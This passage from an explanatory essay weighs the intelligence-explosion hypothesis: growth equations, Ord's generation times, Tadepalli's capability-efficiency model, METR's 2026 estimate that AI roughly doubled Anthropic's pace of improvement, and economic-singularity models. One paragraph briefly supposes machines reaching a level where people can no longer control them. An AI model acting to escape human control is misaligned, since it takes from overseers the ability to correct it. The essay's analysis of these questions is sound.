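Bloom's semiconductor figure shows how low that threshold could be. At one doubling every two years, chip capacity doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. An eighteen-fold fall in productivity over that period means that each doubling took about 14 percent more research than the one before. If machines did all the research, progress would accelerate as long as each doubling raised their research output by more than 14 percent. Twice the chip capacity might let companies run twice as many machine researchers, which could raise output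 by far more than that. But output might rise very little if the extra researchers duplicate one another's work or wait for the same factories and experiments. Falling research productivity therefore doesn't rule out an explosion by itself, and these bottlenecks are the more serious problem.

The same commenter suggests dropping the claim that machines will be orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, because for practical purposes it would be enough if they supplied orders of magnitude more intellectual labour. Chalmers argues similarly in reply to the AI researcher Drew McDermott, who doubted that superintelligence is possible. Even if machines could never have much better ideas than people, Chalmers says, their speed and numbers might bring them close to superintelligence. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved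 in five years.

The Manhattan Project also illustrates the bottleneck objection. About nine tenths of its money was spent on building factories and producing fissile material, so a mind that finished the physics in a second would still have had to wait for the material.

McDermott also objected that ever smaller gains approach a limit. Chalmers answers that his definition of a new generation already requires a minimum gain over the last. That is correct, but the definition doesn't guarantee that there will always be a next generation. As he acknowledges, that again depends on the proportionality thesis.

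On the burden of proof, the commenter under *Summary* cites David Roodman (2020), whose work suggests that economic growth has been hyperbolic over the long run of history. If so, expecting the pattern to continue is hardly extraordinary. But von Foerster's population curve also fitted a very long history shortly before the trend broke, and the commenter concedes that hyperbolic economic growth would not by itself imply a singularity in intelligence.

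Other commenters ask why growth has to be "sustained", when a few days of it might be enough. Thorstad answers that a short burst would resemble population growth between 1800 and 2000, which was impressive but not a break in history. His answer works if machines start well below human intelligence and stop not far above it, but it is weaker if they stop at a level where people can no longer control them. That loss of control could be a break in history even if intelligence rose far less than a thousandfold, although it would not be the explosion that Good described.

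### What the mathematical results of 2026 add

When these arguments first appeared, no machine did original research at the level of leading scientists, but machines now do so in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that dozens of open problems were solved within a few months, either by AI systems alone or by people with heavy AI assistance. In mid-2025, AI's most prominent achievement in mathematics had been a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's internal Claude models.

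The results are also cheap and varied. In October OpenAI released 372 results from about 4,000 problems it had given a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer 2026) reports that 63 percent of them solve the problem fully and another 27 percent settle special cases. The solved problems include 90 of what AI systems regard as the top 500 in mathematics. Each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing. Only 21 percent are counterexamples, so the model was mostly proving or disproving general statements by argument rather than just searching for exceptions.

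This weakens one part of Thorstad's case. Mathematicians had worked on many of these problems for decades, so the easy ideas should already have been found. AI systems still solved them, or helped people solve them, within months. Ideas may well get harder for any given researcher to find, but AI systems can more than make up for that, at least for a while.

Success in mathematics is much weaker evidence that improvements compound. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't make the model that found it any better at finding proofs, or at designing AI. In Chalmers's terms, mathematical ability may rise along with ability in AI design without being the ability that amplifies itself. Even a faster algorithm may make little practical difference. One of the OpenAI results is a faster method for the Fourier transform, a calculation that computers perform constantly, but Aaronson (2026), in *The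 Mathocalypse*, expects nobody to use it in practice soon because the theoretical gain is so tiny. He knows of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results, though he has no doubt that some uses will follow once people understand the ideas behind them.

The mathematical results also amount to a single jump, so Thorstad's objection to the Turing example applies to them. Evidence of compounding would have to show that each generation of models did much of the work of making the next, and that the gains didn't shrink. The results don't show how much of the models' improvement came from earlier models and how much from human researchers with fast-growing computing budgets. Measurements of AI's contribution to AI research are more direct evidence of this.

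Mathematics is also an unusually favourable case, because it needs no laboratory and a computer can check a proof written in a formal language. Leech and colleagues report that 42 percent of the OpenAI results came with a complete proof for Lean, a program that does this checking. A new design for an AI system has no such proof of quality, so someone has to build the system and test it.

### Better components and a self-sustaining process

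The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman raises a different doubt. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, accepts that machines already improve parts of themselves. He gives three examples:

- AlphaZero became superhuman at chess and Go by playing against itself, within a learning framework that people had designed and that stayed fixed.
- The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own coding software and tests the changes on programming benchmarks. Some changes make it better at finding further changes.
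- AlphaEvolve proposes and tests better algorithms, including some used to train the language model it runs on.

In each case people set the objectives and designed the tests. Klainerman argues that this is radically different from a process that keeps itself going with only computing resources, power and data. He compares creating such a process to attempts to create life in the laboratory. Chemists have made many of the components of a cell, but after seventy years they still can't make those components sustain one another, partly because reactions that work separately can fail when other compounds are present.

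The comparison is a fair warning that working parts needn't add up to a working whole. But AI companies are starting from a research process that already works, run by people, and they can hand it over to machines one task at a time. Progress could speed up a great deal before machines did all the work. The size of the speedup depends on how much work people still do. If they kept a tenth of it and machines did the rest instantly, AI research would go ten times faster. That would be dramatic, but the remaining human work would prevent any further speedup.

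Klainerman also doubts that machines can supply the ideas. Today's systems improve at objectives that people give them, such as predicting the next word, and he asks what objective could have led a machine to calculus or from Newton's mechanics to general relativity. He expects improvements in AI that require new ideas to remain human work for the foreseeable future. This is more a forecast than an argument, and the record of 2026 is a reason to be cautious about such forecasts. The forecast also matters less if AI improves mostly through many modest changes. Developers have needed some new ideas since 2010, but they have also gained much from scaling and tuning, which have clear objectives.

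Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) argue in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* that a change counts as an improvement only by some standard, which has to come from outside the model. A model trained to reproduce its predecessor's output perfectly would only duplicate its predecessor. If the same model proposes a change, sets the target and judges the result, a rising score may mean only that the model's output increasingly matches its own judgments.

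Their argument allows for self-improvement without people. A machine that runs experiments or submits proofs to a checker can detect its own errors with no human involved. But models can now produce proposals far faster than anyone can test them, so testing becomes the bottleneck. In mathematics, a proof checker can do much of the testing. In AI research, properly testing a new design may require training a large model and measuring its performance, which takes time and a great deal of computing no matter how quickly machines generate new designs.

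## When self-improvement speeds up, and what measurements show

Slow tests and long training runs hold back self-improvement, but whether its pace rises or falls as the machines get better depends on the exponent p in the growth equation dA/dt = kA^p. Small differences in p have enormous effects.

Suppose that A starts at 1 and k is 1 per year. For any p other than 1, the solution is

A(t) = [1 + (1 − p)t]^(1/(1 − p))

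With p = 0.8, A = (1 + 0.2t)^5, which reaches 2^5, or 32, after five years. With p = 1, A reaches e^5, or about 148, in the same time. With p = 1.2, A = (1 − 0.2t)^(−5), which becomes infinite after five years because the term in brackets reaches zero.

| Years | p = 0.8 | p = 1 | p = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2.5 | 7.6 | 12 | 32 |
| 4 | 19 | 55 | 3,125 |
| 4.5 | 25 | 90 | 100,000 |
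| 5 | 32 | 148 | no finite value |

After one year, the fastest curve is less than 25% higher than the slowest, a gap that rough measurements of AI ability could easily miss. The percentage growth rate is proportional to A^(p − 1), so by the time A reaches 32, the rate has halved if p = 0.8 and doubled if p = 1.2.

### Duplicated effort and harder ideas

Economists have a standard equation for research, which Charles Jones published in 1995. It lets us work out p from two features of the research process:

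dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1 − β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the amount of research labour and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The number λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers repeating one another's work and spending time coordinating. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make only twice as much progress per year. The number β, which is above 0, accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.3, the growth rate that the same researchers can achieve falls by about 19 percent each time A doubles.

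With a fixed number of human researchers, the exponent on A is 1 − β. That is below 1, so growth is slower than exponential. The result can change if AI does the research. Ord describes a version in which A is the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research work it gets out of a given amount of computing. Research labour is then the amount of computing, C, multiplied by A. Putting CA in place of L gives

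dA/dt = δC^λ A^λ A^(1 − β) = δC^λ A^(1 + λ − β)

If C stays constant, this is the original growth equation with p = 1 + λ − β. Growth is therefore hyperbolic when λ is greater than β, that is, when the extra labour from each improvement more than makes up for the next idea being harder to find.

Papers on this subject use the letter r for two different numbers. Ord uses it for the growth exponent, 1 + λ − β. Other authors use it for the returns to research, λ/β, which is the number of times A doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.3, the growth exponent is 1.3 and the returns to research are 2. Both numbers pass 1 at the same point, where λ equals β, but away from that point, knowing one gives little information about the other.

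Each doubling of chip capacity took about 14 percent more research than the last, which puts the returns to research in semiconductors at about 5. This is far above 1, but the calculation treats research labour as the only input.

A measures efficiency, and a gain in efficiency lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips without making any of them more intelligent, so Ord calls the result a "labour explosion". He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

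### Rounds of improvement take time

In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff worked through a simple case of runaway growth, in which computing speed doubles every two years and AI systems take over the research behind it. After the first doubling the AI systems run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The total time, 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... years, adds up to four years, at which point computing speed would be infinite.

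The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that the speed doesn't have to double each round for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite time. If the machines of the nth round are n² times as fast as the first ones, the rounds take 2, 1/2, 2/9 years and so on, which add up to about 3.3 years. If the machines are only n times as fast, the rounds take 2, 1, 2/3 years and so on, and the total grows without limit. A thousand rounds would take about 15 years and a million about 29.

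Ord's contribution, in August 2026, was to show how much depends on the length of these rounds. The equation dA/dt = kA^p treats improvement as continuous, with every tiny gain immediately helping to produce the next. Real systems improve in steps, because someone has to design, train and test a new model before it can contribute. The time one full round takes is the generation time. Ord proves that A reaches infinity at a finite date if, and only if, two conditions hold:

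- The generation times of all the rounds add up to a finite total.
- The gains from all the rounds add up to an infinite total.

If the generation times add up to infinity, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so A is still finite on that date, however large the gains. Suppose every round takes six months and adds the square of the current level. Starting from 1, A rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442 within two and a half years. This is far faster than exponential growth, but A never becomes infinite. In the continuous equation, the same rule (p = 2) makes A infinite at a finite date.

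The gains, by contrast, can be modest. If the generation time halves with every round, adding the same small amount each time is enough for a singularity in the mathematical sense. The doubling time, which forecasters usually track, can therefore be misleading. In the six-month example, the doubling time falls towards zero while the generation time stays the same. Ord also describes an AI system that improves by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after. If that pattern continued, the level would stay finite forever, though many people would take the growth for hyperbolic.

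Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines might take decades, and designing a better way to train models takes months. A system can redesign the software tools around a model in seconds, but those tools are a small part of what makes AI good at research, so such gains would probably run out quickly. He finds it plausible that growth would accelerate while AI shortened the generations, settle into a very fast exponential once they could get no shorter, and level off as the technology approached its limits.

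This doesn't rule out the singularity hypothesis, because the hypothesis doesn't need A to reach infinity. If no round in Solomonoff's example can take less than a month, the first five doublings still take just under four years. Computing speed then doubles every month, which multiplies it by about 4,000 in the following year. Ord himself warns that even a constant tenfold speed-up, with no change in the shape of the curve, would pack a decade of progress into each year.

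### Capability and efficiency

The equation with p = 1 + λ − β assumes that AI can already do all the research and that enough copies of a mediocre researcher can replace a brilliant one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) drops both assumptions. It divides AI research into many tasks, some of which only people can do, and separates progress in capability from progress in efficiency. Capability is the share of the tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is the amount of research AI produces on those tasks per unit of computing.

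Neither kind of progress is enough alone. Tadepalli treats the tasks as complements, so extra work on one only partly makes up for too little work on another. He sets the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one task can replace another, at 0.61. At that value, if AI could do half the tasks and its labour were unlimited, research output could be at most about six times what the human staff would produce alone. If AI could do 90 percent of the tasks, the ceiling would be about 370 times, compared with ten times if no substitution were possible. Better capability raises this ceiling but doesn't supply any labour. If a company's chips provided only as much research labour as its human staff, automating every task would just double its output.

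An explosion therefore requires returns above 1 for both. For efficiency, the returns are the number of times AI research labour doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. For capability, they are the number of times the ceiling doubles. In symbols, the conditions are

λη/β > 1 and λμ/((1 − σ)β) > 1

where η is the percentage gain in efficiency from a 1 percent rise in the level of AI technology, μ is the percentage fall in the share of tasks that only people can do, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. The lower of the two returns determines whether growth accelerates in the long run.

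Tadepalli takes the rate of efficiency progress from earlier studies. He estimates capability by combining the growth in METR's time horizons (the length of task that models complete with a 50% success rate) with the distribution of how long different tasks take people. To do this, he has to make an assumption about how common very long tasks are.

| | Central estimate | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
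| Returns for capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |
| Returns for efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Both central estimates are above 1, but both intervals extend below 1. Tadepalli ran simulations with randomly drawn values for the uncertain inputs, and 49 percent of them produced an explosion. Efficiency had the lower returns in 80 percent of the simulations. Explosions occurred in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress and in 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth. Existing estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten, so the 49 percent figure mostly reflects uncertainty about that rate.

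An explosion in this model can also be gradual. In the long run, each doubling of accumulated research, after allowing for duplication, multiplies the growth rate by 2 to the power of the lower returns minus 1. With returns of 1.07, the growth rate rises by only 5 percent per doubling. If the first doubling took one year and this pattern held from the start, growth would become infinite after 21 years, compared with two years for returns of 2. The 49 percent includes both slow and fast cases, so it is not the probability of a sudden leap to superintelligence.

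The model includes the computing that runs AI researchers, but not the computing needed to train new models or run experiments, either of which could prevent an explosion that the model predicts. It also omits Ord's generation time, because Tadepalli's equations are continuous. The model holds the stock of chips fixed, whereas AI companies are adding chips very quickly. More chips would make progress faster, though the speed-up would no longer come from software alone.

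### How fast AI is improving

The most direct evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

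The estimate is based on an index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the index for Anthropic's models has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports METR's two possible explanations for this gap. The index may have understated the abilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

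METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. This matches the AI-driven pace of 1.7 that Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) derive from the assessment in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Outsiders can't check the 80 percent because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. Other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025.

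A company that switches to a much larger type of model may get a single jump in scores, which would look like acceleration for a while even without a feedback loop. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone who looked only at public models could argue for a single jump at Mythos, the larger class of model that Anthropic introduced in 2026, but he thinks the unreleased models in METR's data rule this out. A LessWrong user, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as the old one also fits well. If that reading is right, progress is still accelerating, but less than the headline figure suggests.

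Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of industry-wide acceleration on three of four measures and traced it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Human researchers developed that technique, so the faster trend after its introduction doesn't by itself show that AI is improving AI.

Time horizons may also be growing faster. METR's original data showed them doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and Tadepalli cites 2026 METR figures of four to seven months. These figures are only loosely comparable because METR has changed its tasks, and METR (2026) found in January that the trend depends somewhat on which tasks it includes. In its January task set, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest.

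Even a perfect measurement of time horizons couldn't settle whether a singularity is coming. A time horizon works like the average time a machine runs before it breaks down. If the machine stops breaking down, that time becomes infinite, although nothing dramatic has happened. Ord points out that an infinite time horizon would likewise mean only that a model never fails at the kinds of task tested. The model might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples.

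### How much faster researchers work

A different approach is to measure the work itself, starting with how much code a company's staff produce. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers contributed eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did before AI did much of the writing, though it adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own view, estimated what an eightfold increase implies for research as a whole. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, the simplest economic model has their total output rising by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

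This answer depends very little on how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results. The total is between about 2.75 and 2.9 across a wide range of assumptions. If code is a poor substitute for other work, AI must have made coding enormously faster to produce an eightfold increase, and researchers have gained a lot of time for everything else. If code is a good substitute, researchers have moved most of their time into coding, and the speed-up per hour is smaller.

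The quality of the code is a bigger problem, because AI often writes more lines than a person would for the same function, and people use it for programs they would never have bothered to write. Kwa allows for these effects, and his central estimate is that researchers get about 2.5 times as much done. Progress speeds up by less because experiments also need computing. He cites a formula in which the speed-up of research equals the speed-up of labour to the power 0.55 when computing doesn't change. Making labour 2.8 times as productive then makes research 1.8 times as fast, and doubling the speed of research requires labour to be about 3.5 times as productive.

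Asking researchers how much AI helps them is simpler but less reliable. In a METR experiment in early 2025, experienced software developers believed that AI had made them about 20 percent faster, when it had made them about 20 percent slower. In a May review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR (2026) judged that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. AI tools have improved greatly since the 2025 experiment, so its result is weak evidence of their value today, but it is still a good reason to distrust people's impressions of their own speed.

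Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, runs the calculation in the opposite direction. She works at METR but did not take part in the Anthropic assessment or see the unredacted version. If AI has doubled the pace of progress, she asks, how much faster must it have made the researchers? She gets to her answer in three steps:

- Progress comes partly from larger training runs and partly from better software. To double the total through software alone, software must improve two to three times as fast.
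- Better software requires both labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of the software speed-up, which gives a factor of about 4 to 9.
- Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months the factor must be higher still. Cotra suggests about 10.

She stresses that the result is very uncertain. It is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff informally report, though self-reports are often unreliable. It is far above the 3.5 that Kwa's formula gives for a doubling. Most of the difference comes from the first and last steps, since Kwa's formula covers only research speed and ignores ideas getting harder to find.

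Cotra argues that a naive extrapolation from these numbers implies superintelligence within a year, because as models improve, they speed up researchers more, which brings the next improvement sooner. But on her figures, a tenfold gain in labour has produced only a twofold gain in progress. To double the speed of software research again without more computing for experiments, labour would have to rise another fourfold, even if ideas got no harder to find. AI may well supply that much labour quickly, but the extrapolation requires it to keep doing so at every step.

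### Faster research and self-sustaining acceleration

A company whose researchers work twice as fast can make twenty years of progress in ten. If the speed-up stays at two, progress follows the same curve in half the time. An intelligence explosion requires the improvements AI makes to keep raising the pace of research by enough to outweigh its growing difficulty. Tadepalli's stricter definition requires the acceleration to continue with a fixed number of chips and human researchers.

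Nobody at Anthropic or anywhere else has measured how fast AI would improve with a fixed supply of chips, because companies keep adding more. Kwa estimates that computing grows threefold each year. Steady growth can't explain why progress sped up, but it contributes to the pace, and without it some or all of the acceleration might fade. METR's assessment compares progress before and after October 2025. That is enough to detect a faster pace, but one year of data can't show much about whether the pace will keep rising.

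If every improvement makes the next one harder, as Cotra argues, AI has to contribute more and more just to hold progress at twice the old rate. A year at the faster pace is therefore some evidence of feedback, because it suggests that AI's contribution has been growing. However, that contribution doesn't have to grow as much to hold a pace steady as to raise it, and growth in computing also helped.

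Another reason for caution is that AI can't yet do some of the work. Bot Mutiny reports that METR found AI was not yet making highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers saw early signs that it might soon. If humans still have to do those parts, they will limit the whole process, as Tadepalli's ceiling describes. But according to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

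Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project now all expect that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. They define this milestone roughly as the point where a company would rather lose all its human researchers than all its AI ones. In August, even the member of the group who expected the fastest progress gave it only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. They revised their forecasts five days after METR's assessment and relied heavily on it, so they would have to reverse part of the revision if the true acceleration turned out to be near the bottom of METR's range.

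Better data would help more than further extrapolation. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in his model, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24 percent. Ord wants AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining (when a model first learns to predict text) and the reinforcement learning that follows. If each round still brought the same percentage gain, growth would become exponential, perhaps very fast, if those times stopped falling, and the growth rate would keep rising if they continued to fall.

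## Whether machine intelligence would make economic growth explode

Even if AI research keeps accelerating, the economy may not. Output also depends on power stations, factories, permits, human labour and what customers want to buy. Better machines lead to runaway growth only if they can do most of the work people now do for pay, and if the extra output goes into more machines and research, which raise output again.

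In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2021) defines an economic singularity as a boundary beyond which growth rises rapidly because improvements in information technology cascade through the economy. He sets the threshold at 20 percent growth a year, which doubles output in under four years. At 2 percent, roughly the usual US rate, doubling takes 35 years. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) use "explosive growth" to mean growth at about ten times today's rate, or around 30 percent a year for the world economy. Neither definition requires output to become infinite.

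### Two routes to an economic singularity

Nordhaus's demand-side route depends on what people buy. Suppose productivity rises 10 percent a year in computing and 1 percent in everything else, and computing takes a tenth of all spending. Overall growth is then 1.9 percent. If falling prices lead people to devote nine tenths of their spending to computing, growth reaches 9.1 percent. It can't pass 10 percent, so this route leads to fast growth but not to a singularity. If people instead spend their savings from cheaper computing on nursing and haircuts, growth sinks towards 1 percent, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease.

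Nordhaus finds a mild case of Baumol's cost disease in the US data. The industries whose prices fell fastest also lost a little of their share of spending, which reduced growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

The supply-side route has no such ceiling, because machines are products too. If machines can do nearly all the work, firms can turn output into more machines without waiting for the population to grow. Whether they can do so depends on the elasticity of substitution between machines and labour. The usual formula, with equal weights on the two, is

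Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here Y is output, K is capital (the machines), L is labour and σ is the elasticity. If labour stays at 1 while capital rises from 1 to 100, output reaches 1/(0.005 + 0.5), or about 1.98, when σ is 0.5 and ρ is therefore −1. When σ is 2, ρ is 0.5 and output reaches (5 + 0.5)², or 30.25.

| Capital | Output, σ = 0.5 | Output, σ = 1 | Output, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
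| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30.25 |
| 10,000 | 1.9998 | 100 | 2,550 |

With the low elasticity, output never reaches 2, however many machines there are, because labour has become the scarce input. Capital's share of income falls from a half to 1 percent, since another machine adds almost nothing to output. With the high elasticity, capital's share rises to 91 percent and labour hardly limits output. The same formula applies to tasks. If K stands for the tasks that AI does cheaply and L for the ones it can't do, a low elasticity means that the tasks AI can't do limit output, and even unlimited success at the others raises it only modestly.

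Nordhaus's simulation of the supply-side route assumes an elasticity of 1.25, a constant labour force and machines that become 10 percent more productive every year. Capital's share of income rises slowly for decades, and after about 70 years growth becomes extremely fast. By then machines do almost everything, so output is proportional to the stock of machines. If firms and households save a fifth of output, and a dollar's worth of machinery produces 50 cents a year, the stock grows by 10 percent a year before wear and tear. As the machines improve, that rate itself rises by a tenth each year, to 11 percent, then 12.1 percent. This is double-exponential growth, the kind Kurzweil prefers. The economist Robin Hanson points out in *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on Overcoming Bias, that growth accelerates in this model even though the rate of innovation never changes.

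### Nordhaus's tests and their 2026 update

If the economy were on the supply-side route, several trends should be visible long before growth reached 20 percent. Nordhaus tested for six of them in American data. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) keeps three of his tests, drops the other three and adds new ones.

| Expected sign | Nordhaus's finding | Stanford, July 2026 |
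|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Unclear, close to 1 | Dropped as too hard to measure |
| Productivity growth rising | No | No break from recent levels |
| Capital's share of income rising | Yes, slowly | Strong evidence |
| Capital rising ever faster relative to output | No | Dropped, direction unclear |
| Information technology's share of capital rising | Yes, slowly | Mild or strong evidence, depending on the measure |
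| Large productivity gains that official figures miss | No | Dropped for lack of regular data |

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. Productivity growth had peaked in the 1950s and slowed sharply after 1970. The two trends that pointed toward a singularity were so slow that, if they continued, growth would not reach 20 percent until about 2100 or later.

The Stanford team weakens one of Nordhaus's negative results. He expected capital to grow faster than output, but in an economy of self-improving machines each unit of capital would eventually produce more and more, so the ratio of capital to output would fall. The lack of a rise in this ratio is therefore poor evidence against a singularity.

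Of Stanford's twelve indicators, six are neutral, four give mild evidence of a transformation, and two give strong evidence: capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets. The team compares each indicator with its 2010 level, so an older trend that has simply continued can count as strong evidence, and it describes both of these shares as continuing their historical rise. The indicators for growth in output, labour productivity and total factor productivity (output growth that extra labour and capital don't explain) are all neutral. Overall, the team sees no decisive evidence of transformation.

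### The case for explosive growth

Output in rich countries has grown at a fairly steady rate, partly because nobody can manufacture workers. Doubling the machines and the workers roughly doubles output, and better ideas, which any number of firms can use at once, raise it further. For much of history, higher output also fed more people, who supplied more labour and more inventions, so growth sped up. This loop broke when richer people chose to have fewer children, which is also why population stopped following von Foerster's curve. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that AI could restore the loop, because a company could use its output to build more AI workers. They consider nine objections and think most are unlikely to be decisive. They conclude that explosive growth is plausible, but that high confidence in it is not warranted.

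The argument for explosive growth depends more on machines that can build machines than on machines that can do research. In their review of growth models, Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth even if humans still did the research. Automating research would bring that rise sooner but might not cause it alone. AI companies, however, are much further along in automating software and research than construction and manufacturing.

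*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) gives research a larger role. In its model, progress in one field helps research in others, and higher output funds more research in all of them. Growth explodes if these two feedback loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation in other sectors produce a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this as long as automation spreads to new tasks fast enough, but the result depends heavily on that condition, and the simulation is simple.

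*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, June 2026) presents a model in which data leads to runaway growth. Work leaves records, such as call transcripts and legal files, which developers can use to train AI for the same work. More data makes machines better at the tasks they already do and makes it worth automating others. With a fixed stock of capital, this process is slow in the long run. For example, the share of tasks left to people might halve between year 10 and year 20, then take until year 40 to halve again. Machines could do the remaining tasks, but paying people is cheaper at the going price of computing.

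The result changes when firms can also add capital. More output leaves more data, which makes capital more productive, and part of the higher output goes into further capital. If the productivity of capital rises in proportion to Y^ω, where ω is any number above 0, then, leaving out wear and tear,

dY/dt = gY^(1 + ω)

where g is the growth rate at the start, when Y is 1. This is the same equation as the one for self-improving AI, with a growth exponent above 1, so output becomes infinite at a finite date. Data or capital accumulation alone would give only finite growth.

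In Farboodi and colleagues' model, unlike Nordhaus's, growth can explode without an elasticity of substitution above 1. Tasks can be poor substitutes for one another even if a machine can perfectly replace the person doing any one of them. As firms automate more tasks, fewer remain in which a shortage of labour can limit output.

However, a finite time can still be long. The equation reaches infinity after 1/(ωg) years. Starting from 3 percent growth, that is 33 years if ω is 1 and 333 years if ω is 0.1. The theorem shows that such a date exists but doesn't determine when it falls. It also assumes a fixed list of tasks, so if new kinds of work kept appearing faster than data about them, people would keep a role for longer.

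### The case for slower growth

Most economists who doubt an explosion appeal to what they call weak links. The space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986 because a rubber seal failed, and the quality of its other parts made no difference. Conversable Economist's *growth effects of ai modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports that the economist Charles Jones uses this example. It also notes that a desktop computer now has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet the American economy has kept growing at around 2 percent a year. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, explains that a computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. On this view, the large gains come only after machines take over the vast majority of such steps.

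Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones gave the argument its modern form in 2017. They treated AI as a further stage of automation that spreads from task to task on a schedule set outside the model, and they assumed that machines and people get no better at any given task. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), they found that AI could in principle take over the production of ideas and cause a singularity, but that sectors that are hard to improve keep growth bounded. Full automation of both goods and ideas would remove that bound. The 2017 paper explores possibilities and doesn't forecast a growth rate.

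Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, attach numbers to it. They set the elasticity between tasks at 0.3, so tasks are very poor substitutes, and ask what would happen if AI did some of them in unlimited quantities. If those tasks now account for a share s of GDP, output rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software is about 2 percent of GDP, so infinite software would raise GDP by less than 1 percent. Cognitive work that people could do remotely might account for a third of GDP, and an infinite amount of it would raise GDP by about 19 percent (Jones and Tonetti report 18). Even if 95 percent of all tasks could be done in unlimited amounts, output would be only 3.6 times as large.

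These figures understate the possible gain because the formula holds the output of every other task fixed. Jones and Tonetti's third of GDP is half of what labour earns. If the displaced workers moved into the remaining jobs, which are the weak links, and doubled the output there, the gain would be about 48 percent instead of 19. That would still be a one-off rise, not explosive growth.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate a future in which automation speeds up research and research speeds up automation. In one version, machines keep gaining on workers as fast as they have in American business since 1950, by about 3.6 percentage points a year. Growth then rises from 2 percent to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would be with steady growth. In the other version, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, gaining on workers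 by 9.5 points a year. Growth starts at 4.2 percent, nears 10 percent by 2040 and becomes infinite around 2060, unless some essential tasks always need a person.

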